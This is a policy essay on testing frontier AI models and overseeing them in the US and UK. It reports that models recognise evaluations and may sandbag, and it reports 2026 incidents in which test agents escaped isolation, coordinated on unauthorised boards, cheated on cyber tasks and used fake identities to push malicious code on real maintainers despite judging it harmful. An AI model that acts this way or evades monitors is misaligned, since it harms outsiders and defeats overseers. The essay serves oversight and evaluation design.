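### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. A dangerous model might instead recognise the test and behave well because of it. If this happens in half the cases that the test would otherwise have caught, the catch rate falls from 70% to 35%, and the probability of danger after a null result rises from 1.7% to 3.7%. Repeating the test doesn't help if the model recognises it every time, because 300 clean runs would all have the same fault.

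Recent models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with two UK AISI co-authors, showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked which were which. The study scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of closed models, the newest did best.

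These scores measure whether a model can recognize a test. A model with that ability may never consider whether it is being tested, or may consider it and act no differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead if researchers don't specify whether they measured the ability, its use, or its effect on behavior.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this 2025 model generally behaved unusually well after recognising one. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that recognition, misbehaviour increased in some cases, although the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test makes the model pay more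 attention to its ethical principles. This is less sinister than deliberate deception, but it makes the test result misleading in the same way. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' saying they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The evaluator considered the test results unreliable because the model had so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Declining was better than reporting that no problems were found and putting the caveat in a footnote, because officials might have read only the result.

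Tests of what a model can do have a related weakness, because a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 risk report, considers this possible, either on human instructions or by the model's own choice. The company also thinks its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

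Testers can try to make the test harder to recognise. UK AISI built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered that they might be in a test much less often than with the standard version of the software. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used simulated work of this kind to check whether four models would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case. The realism makes that result more convincing, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues therefore treat the rate at which models mention tests as a lower limit on how often they recognise them.

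Testers with access to a model's internals can also suppress its recognition that it is being tested, as Anthropic did, and see whether its behaviour changes. Government testers who can only send requests and read answers can't do this.

### False alarms

In the opening example, a test with a 70% catch rate would raise the alarm about 35 of the 50 dangerous models and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 35 of the 130 alarms, or 27%, would be right. A 27% chance of danger is far above the 2% threshold, so the government should still restrict a model that triggers the alarm, but it should expect to be wrong almost three times out of four.

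A confirming test is therefore valuable. If a second test has the same error rates as the first but errs for unrelated reasons, a second alarm raises the probability from 27% to 72%. The second alarm adds much less if both tests use the same unrealistic scenario.

Some false alarms come from giving the tester advantages that a real attacker would lack. In the Gray Swan competition, participants saw the agent's whole conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the success rates as measures of security in real use. They add that a low rate can still matter when an agent reads thousands of outside messages a day. At a 0.5% success rate, about five of every 1,000 malicious messages as good as the participants' would succeed, but the number of such messages an agent receives depends on the attackers.

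A long search can also find real failures that are too rare to come up in practice. Jones and colleagues raise this concern about methods that adjust prompts until the model misbehaves. The same methods can miss common failures if they search in the wrong place. For accidental failures, testers should estimate how often ordinary requests would cause them. Rarity is less reassuring for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can search just as the testers did and reuse what works.

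High scores can be false alarms too. UK AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks and all five cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for an attack it can't carry out. Testers can check for this by reading the record of what the model did.

A model that recognises a test can look worse than it is, as well as better. In November 2026, OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Many had correctly concluded that they were being tested but were wrong about the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they worked out that it was about respecting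 warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the genuine warnings for an attack.

The study matched test cases with real ones only roughly, and six models are a small sample. It also relied on records of real use, which a developer has and a government usually doesn't. Before treating the lower score as a sign of danger, a government could ask the developer for such a comparison and keep access limited until it arrives.

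## What if the risk is the model's own conduct during a test?

A test of an AI agent can harm someone while it is still running, as well as later if the results mislead officials into bad decisions. In July 2026, agents that the UK government was testing tried to trick real software developers into accepting malicious code, although nobody had told them to.

This risk differs from misuse because the model itself causes the harm. When OpenAI planned safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra, it dealt with malicious users separately from unauthorised actions by the model. A tester can check for misuse by playing a malicious user, but to test the model's own conduct, the tester has to vary the model's situation: how hard the task is, which tools are available, any limits in the instructions, and what happens after the first attempts fail.

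A model may also cause harm while testers are measuring something else. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent that finds the hidden text gets full marks whether it broke into the practice network or stole the answer from someone outside the exercise.

The test itself can cause the harm. Strong elicitation gives an agent more opportunities to take actions that aren't permitted. If a chatbot writes something dangerous about a pathogen in a secure room, the testers can keep the answer secret, but an agent with an internet connection may act before anyone reads its output.

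### UK AISI's runs of 25 to 28 July 2026

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the July exercise was meant to compare an existing cyber range (a simulated company network for hacking exercises) with a new one, not to study misconduct. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. As was common practice, UK AISI left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking. Internet access was meant to let the agents download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker.

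In 10 of the 122 runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the limits of the test. UK AISI's figures imply this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind. Because the runs influenced one another, the 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this again. The lack of cases among the other five models is also weak evidence. By the rule of three, no cases in 44 independent runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 7% for the five models combined.

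In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

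The behaviour began on 25 July, but UK AISI noticed it only on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reading the agent's record within minutes, and staff had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so the alert might have come later or not at all if the agent had used a more ordinary connection.

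Several things contributed to the misconduct. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, although other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. OpenAI explains that the instructions named the networks agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explicitly cover what agents could do on the internet. UK AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Test conditions therefore need a review date, as test targets do.

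### What the agent answered and what it did

UK AISI could not establish how far Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, the website that hosted the project, was likely "genuinely real". The agent still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by replaying the incident in a simulation. A model can take in only so much text at once, so in long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked the model whether an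 attack would do harm.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. After 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other models they tested also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on how the question was worded.

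Anthropic's own replays found a larger difference between models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. All these rates depend on where the replay starts. They measure how often a model begins an attack once an agent has got close to one, and provide little evidence of how often an agent would get that close.

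Because a model's answers can differ from its actions, a government can't test for this risk with a questionnaire. Monitoring is also harder. Mythos 5 often justified its attack with bad reasoning, such as inferring that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants. A monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning may accept such excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's view that one of its monitors would probably have missed a different incident for this reason. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in the UK tests immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Monitors should check an agent's actions, including where its traffic goes, as well as its written reasoning.

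### The September simulation

UK AISI next built a test for the behaviour it had found by accident. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 scenarios for *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. In each, an agent faces a hard hacking exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by mistake. Another model simulated the network, the websites and the people, so nothing was connected to the real internet. The researchers ran each scenario up to five times from the same starting point, with the cyber classifiers off.

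GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects outside its scope in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, never did. The figures count a run as an attack only if the agent tried to deliver malicious code. Some runs used up their budget before reaching that stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

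The researchers looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had triggered the behaviour most often in early tests. Adding one sentence, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", reduced attacks by GPT-6 Astra from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Clear instructions take little effort to write and evidently help a lot, but an attack rate of 8% is still too high for an agent that can reach real people.

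GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs in these ten scenarios, while the two older models never asked. The testers' standard software always sent the same automatic reply, which told the model to use its best judgement and proceed. In 44% of runs, GPT-6 Astra treated this reply as permission. Software that paused the run until a person replied would have been safer, because that person would have had a chance to prevent harm.

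### What a simulated rate can show

The 29.2% is a share of runs in scenarios the researchers meant to bring out the behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-6 Astra would attack someone in ordinary jobs. Estimating that also requires knowing how often real work puts an agent in a similar situation. If the agent behaves as it did in the simulation, there would be about 29 attacks per million jobs if such situations arise in one job in 10,000, and about 2,900 if they arise in one in 100. The simulation can't show which figure is more realistic, and neither accounts for the safeguards that would normally block many attempts.

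Simulated rates are better for comparisons. When the scenarios stay the same, a change in the rate probably comes from a change in the instructions or the model. Even then, models differ in how often they recognise a simulation, which Souly and colleagues consider the main limitation of their results. An agent might attack because it has worked out that nobody will be hurt, or hold back because it suspects its conduct is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

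OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. In realistic browsing and office work, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take damaging or unauthorised actions. Its account of the safety testing also describes GPT-6 Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. Both sets of results could be right, since a model may behave better in routine work and worse when it keeps failing at a nearly impossible hacking task. A government should therefore report such rates by situation, because an average could hide a high rate in a situation that matters.

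### The summer's incidents in company tests

OpenAI had this problem before UK AISI did. In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed a break-in by AI agents that had escaped from one of OpenAI's internal security evaluations. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. METR's investigation, published the same month, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

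Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during its own security evaluations. Anthropic now counts four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

| Tester | How the agents reached outsiders | How long it took to act or disclose |
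|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Testers left internet access on | Three days from the first actions to the alert |
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Agents broke out of the test | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it |
| Anthropic | A partner misconfigured the test | Anthropic disclosed incidents in July from tests that dated back to April |

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another case, which its testing partner Irregular had found. According to the Indian Express, Meta, Google and Moonshot AI have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents. Companies share testing contractors, so one contractor's mistake could affect several companies and any government that hires the same contractor.

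The incidents show that an agent can still reach real systems after being told it is isolated. Telling it so may even increase the risk, because an agent that believes the statement has a reason to treat real systems as part of a simulation. Testers need to check the connection from inside the test environment before each exercise and throughout it.

Monitoring also has to cover testing, which developers had treated as less risky than public release. OpenAI responded by monitoring GPT-6 Astra for risky actions whenever it acts as an agent, including during training and evaluation, and said it would recommend security controls to outside testers. Old records are worth searching too. Anthropic scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. UK AISI had scanned about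 40,000 of its own past transcripts by the time iTnews reported on the case.

Notice to victims was the weakest part. Hugging Face had to disclose an attack before the company responsible had identified its own agents as the source. A victim in that position can't tell whether the attack comes from a criminal, a foreign state or a test that someone could switch off.

### The October 2026 practices

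In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US networks, issued ten voluntary practices for AI developers whose agents misbehave during training or evaluation. CAISSI developed them with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA. ExecutiveGov describes five phases into which the practices fall. The table pairs the steps it mentions with what the summer's incidents suggest each phase should cover:

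| Phase | Recommended steps | Lesson from the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Get ready for incidents before they happen | Write down the limits, check that the task is solvable within them, and decide who can stop the run |
| Detecting | Watch for unexpected activity | Watch each run live, including its network traffic |
| Responding | Shut down undesired behaviour | Stop related runs too, since agents may be sharing accounts |
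| Recovering | Confirm containment before agents resume work | Remove whatever the agents left on other people's systems |
| Reporting | Notify the government | Notify the people affected at the same time |

The practices apply when an agent, without instruction, undermines rules or controls that its operator has set. This makes the preparing phase important, because if nobody has written down what the agent may do on the internet, the developer can argue afterwards that the agent broke no rule and there was no incident to report.

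The practices build on NIST's guidance for handling computer security incidents and on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models securely. This is sensible because much of the work, such as isolating machines and preserving records, is the same whether the intruder is a person or an agent. But the practices are voluntary, like the White House accord that six companies signed the month before. Notifying the government also does little to help a software maintainer with malicious code in the queue, unless an official passes the warning on.

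### Realism against containment

After the July incident, UK AISI promised tighter network controls and said that testers would have to justify internet access instead of getting it by default. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI then decided to run future evaluations without internet access. Such tests can still measure cyber capability, as results from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, show. In results published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the simulated network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that all the runs took place with the internet off.

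Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that this sealed range had no real users, no cloud services and no security staff responding to the attack. UK AISI's earlier range had similar gaps, but they matter more in a test of conduct, because the test can't show whether an agent would leave outsiders alone if it has no way to reach them.

A sealed test can also go wrong. An error in Zero Energy's network gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI had intended. It stayed inside the range and affected only the results, but a similar error at the outer boundary could have given the agents internet access, as happened in Anthropic's tests. Sealing a test also doesn't stop the agent from working out where it is. In an earlier experiment, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs safely. The agent identified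 the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

The case for realism is that some behaviour may not appear until an agent does long, varied work on real networks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, emerged only during monitored use inside the company, which followed a 24-hour review. It argues for relying less on tests before release and more on gradual release with live monitoring. Gradual release would provide realism without an invented scenario. It would also expose the company's own systems first, and the company can at least accept that risk.

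I think governments should keep tests sealed by default and simulate the outsiders. The July runs are a poor argument for open access, because the testers wanted it mainly for tools and realistic attack conditions, not to study how agents treat strangers. A stock of approved tools inside the range would have met much of that need. If a simulation can't answer a question about conduct, testers could open connections to a few named sites and use a monitor that can block an action before it leaves the test. They would still miss some behaviour, and should say so when they report a null result.

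### Who could consent, and what do testers owe them?

Security testers normally work with the permission of the system's owner. UK AISI could permit attacks on its own range, but it could not give permission for the two developers the agent targeted. Nobody could have asked them beforehand, because nobody knew the agent would choose them. GitHub could agree to a test of its platform, and a maintainer could volunteer a project, but neither could consent for GitHub's users or the people who later install the software. A parliament could make an open test lawful, but those people still would not have consented.

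People agree more readily to a test that exposes them to less risk. Testers could recruit maintainers who accept that an AI agent may approach them under a false name within the next six months, and give these volunteers projects that nobody else uses. The volunteers would be more suspicious than most people, so the agent's success rate would be a poor guide to how often it could deceive others. But the testers would still learn whether the agent tried to deceive the volunteers, which is the conduct they want to test.

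When an agent reaches people who never agreed to be part of the test, the tester should stop the activity quickly, warn them directly and help them clean up. UK AISI did much of this. It told GitHub before it published its report, worked with the company to remove what the agent had left and notify the users involved, and contacted other affected parties. It published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert, and later agreed to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review. UK AISI doesn't mention compensation in its public account. A government that exposes people to a risk without their consent should pay for the time they spend checking their systems, even if they find no damage.

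Secrecy makes these duties harder to meet, because an agency that runs a classified exercise may not want to reveal which model it was testing or why. But the people affected mostly need to know what reached them, when, and what to check. Officials can agree on the wording of the warning before the exercise starts, so that an argument about classification doesn't delay it while someone could still approve malicious code.

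## Who sets the target, and who checks the result?

UK AISI designed the July exercise, ran it, investigated what went wrong and published its own mistakes. In the United States, several agencies and companies share this work, and the one formal threshold is secret. As of December 2026, they divide it roughly like this:

| Work | Who sets the standard | Who applies it | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
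| Testing under agreements with developers | CAISSI and partner agencies, with no announced pass mark | CAISSI, with experts from other agencies | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical |
| Classified benchmark | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | The NSA's director | Cyber only |
| Audits under the White House accord | The companies | The companies' own teams and the auditors they hire | Cyber, biological and chemical, and models that break into other systems |

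### Testing by agreement

CAISSI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The earlier agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the government access to major new models before and after release. They did not provide for publishing the results, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. In May 2026 the center, then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

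According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which it needs to test the models' capabilities. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

The figure of 40 is as hard to interpret as the 139 findings from CAMLIS, because a week of automated questions and two months of expert work would each count as one evaluation. It is also unclear from the announcement whether any result changed a release. The word "frequently" suggests that some models arrived with their safeguards on, so the results for those models would be only a lower limit on what they can do.

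Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS taskforce, which the center has chaired since November 2024. NIST lists the taskforce's subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. This breadth is useful because no single agency could judge a model's answers on all of these subjects. The taskforce gives feedback on evaluations but has no announced power to delay a release.

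### What Executive Order 14409 does

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House began work on an executive order. Trump called off a first signing because he didn't want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to carry out section 3, which has two main parts.

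A classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities includes a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead this work, and NIST has only a consulting role. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the White House's National Cyber Director. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA's director sets the threshold or only decides which models reach it.

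The other part is a voluntary framework with three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

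The section also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Under the order, a developer whose model crosses the threshold may therefore refuse access and release the model the next day.

Thirty days is enough for the most intensive tier of UK AISI's pilot approach, which takes several weeks, but the order allows less. If the framework ever covered biology, thirty days would be too short for a trial like the eight-week laboratory study of novices. In Rosen and O’Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a collection of comments from a policy institute, Theo Bearman observes that outside evaluators already struggle to reach conclusions in the time companies give them. He wants longer access and clear expectations about what companies must do with the findings. The order also provided no new money.

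A model that stays inside a company may never get a review, because the 30 days run up to a planned release. O'Brien points out that developers use their best models internally first and may never release some of them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal evaluation, which shows that a model can harm outsiders before it has any customers.

### How voluntary is it?

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to limit the release. OpenAI launched the model more widely in July, after the administration approved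 it.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that one president can now decide in secret which companies may release their models. An article in Just Security argues that a mandatory system would need authority from either an existing law, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one passed by Congress.

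The evidence of government pressure is good, since OpenAI itself described the request. Both cases show that officials were willing to restrict models before the framework for doing so was final. Because of that timing, the cases don't show how officials use the classified threshold.

The benchmark could matter more later. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observes that the order rules out a mandatory system but creates something that system would need, a way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

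### A framework of seven pages

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using them (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or confirm who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

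The government has since refused to release the document. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's argument that frontier models should undergo rigorous testing but the public should know how the government decides.

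On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary of the reply, describes them:

| Record | Pages |
|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 |
| Draft executive order from May, which the government cites on legal authority | 7 |
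| 28 messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have early access | 46 |

The government argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that the partner lists came from companies' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. The messages are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners for at least five weeks before the framework was final.

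### Should the standard be secret?

Supporters of secrecy have a good case for hiding the test tasks. If a task requires an agent to break in through flaws that the NSA has found in widely used network equipment, publishing the task would reveal those flaws to attackers. Developers could also train a model on published tasks, or train it to fail them so that it avoids review. Secrecy also saves time, because a public consultation on every change to the benchmark could take longer than the gap between new models.

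Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy differently. It argues that there is little to hide because nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the review mainly gives the government a head start on new offensive and defensive abilities. That is a reason for an intelligence agency to keep quiet about what it learns, but also for the public not to treat the review as a safety check.

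Critics object most to the NSA's double role. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. UK AISI's results depended heavily on the token budget, so a classified benchmark with a small budget could place a dangerous model well below the threshold, and the same error could recur with every later model. An outside specialist could spot the problem from the budget without seeing the tasks.

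The order also covers only cyber capabilities. Bearman wants it to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as the ability to speed up AI research. The order creates a formal threshold for the risk the government knows most about, and leaves biological misuse and misbehaving agents to other programmes with no announced threshold.

De Mooy proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades, the US government has published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance levels at which its rules apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests that it likewise publish the capabilities that trigger a review of an AI model.

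The comparison isn't perfect, because a company can read a key length off a specification but has to run a test to measure hacking ability. A public threshold would therefore have to describe the kind of test. For example, a model could cross the threshold if it takes over a network that would take an expert 20 hours, and does so in more than half of 20 attempts with 50 million tokens each. The network could stay secret. Developers could build a similar one to check their own models, and outsiders could argue about whether 20 hours is the right level. UK AISI publishes roughly this much about its own tests, so it's hard to believe that all seven pages of the framework have to be secret.

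The rules for choosing trusted partners are even easier to publish. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to one political party's national committee but not the other's. Without public criteria, nobody could tell whether that choice broke the rules.

### Outside assessors and what they would cost

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors of AI models. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term technical work for the government. Officials with clearances would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud computing services this way. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners.

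The centers have secure facilities and staff with relevant experience. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model counts as covered. According to the proposal, another layer of review takes time and resources, but this is manageable because the centers already have contracts with the Defense Department.

Those contracts are also a weakness. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the assessors would be independent of the developers but would depend on the department whose standard they were checking. They might hesitate to report that the benchmark was badly designed. Having them also report to Congress's intelligence committees would reduce this problem.

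How much delay assessors add depends on what they assess. An assessor that needs ten days with every model uses a third of the longest possible access period. One that instead examines the benchmark twice a year and repeats the tests on a few models doesn't delay most releases, and can still find errors such as a token budget that is too small. The second arrangement seems a better use of scarce experts for a new benchmark.

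Bearman suggests setting standards under which qualified third parties could get access to models for red teaming. This would spread the workload and bring in people who don't depend on the Defense Department, but it would also increase the risk of model theft.

### The condition of the testing centre

CAISSI is small for the work it has to do. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (8 November 2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

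By August the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress were asking why. It helped write the October practices for agents that misbehave, but those are guidance for companies and contain no test results.

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The NSA's director has to consult Cairncross about covered models, and Cairncross's office withheld the framework. If he also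 supervises the center's senior staff, they will find it harder to contradict the classified benchmark in public.

Some people think the move could help by giving the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A Commerce Department office that relies on voluntary agreements can't make a company delay a release, but a government request was enough to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 in June. A tester with quick access to the president's staff may therefore have more influence over a release than one who publishes a report a month later.

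Critics fear that officials close to the president could change or bury findings that embarrass the industry. But NIST left the 2024 CAMLIS report unpublished even when the center was fully inside the Commerce Department, further from the White House. The center could benefit from access to the White House and keep more of its independence if a law gave it a fixed budget and required it to publish at least a summary of each evaluation.

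UK AISI has a budget of around $80 million, compared with a possible $10 million for the US center. It has published success rates for named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the token budgets it used, faults in its practice networks and an account of its July incident. The larger budget helps explain why it can run more tests, but not why the US center stopped publishing, since releasing a finished report costs little.

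British reports partly make up for the lack of published American results, since they cover many of the same models, but this may not continue. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI might get some models only after release, and the United States would lose one of the few outside checks on its results.

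### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the center, did not sign. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four voluntary commitments: internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board to oversee both.

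At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies set dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards, and aim for a board committee to meet and review compliance |

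The auditors are therefore due to start a month before the standards exist. They could use that month to learn how the company works. But if they help write the standards, they will later be checking their own work, which is also what critics object to in the NSA's role.

The companies will also choose and pay the auditors. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit outside evaluation firms' access or stop using them, and that the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor the accord. According to Crowell & Moring, the signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which could raise antitrust concerns. New California laws create a process for validating AI auditors, which could make it harder for a company to hire a weak one.

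### What government testing adds to an audit

Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn reasonably asked, in comments to the Associated Press, why the government should test models too if companies have their own teams and hire auditors. One reason is that audits and capability tests measure different things. An auditor might confirm that a company's filter blocks 99% of the dangerous biology questions on its list, but a government specialist who knows about real plots might see that the list omits an entire route to a weapon. For nuclear risk, an auditor without a clearance couldn't judge the answers, which is why Anthropic needed NNSA.

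A government can also run one test on every company's models, with the same tools and token budget. Six auditors using six different sets of internal standards will produce reports that are hard to compare. A government tester doesn't lose a client by reporting bad news, although political pressure can also discourage it from doing so.

Auditors can stay inside a company all year, read its training records and watch the internal models that the 30-day review may never reach. An auditor would have been more likely than CAISSI to notice that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages. The two checks work best together, with auditors watching how a company controls its models and government testers measuring what those models can do.

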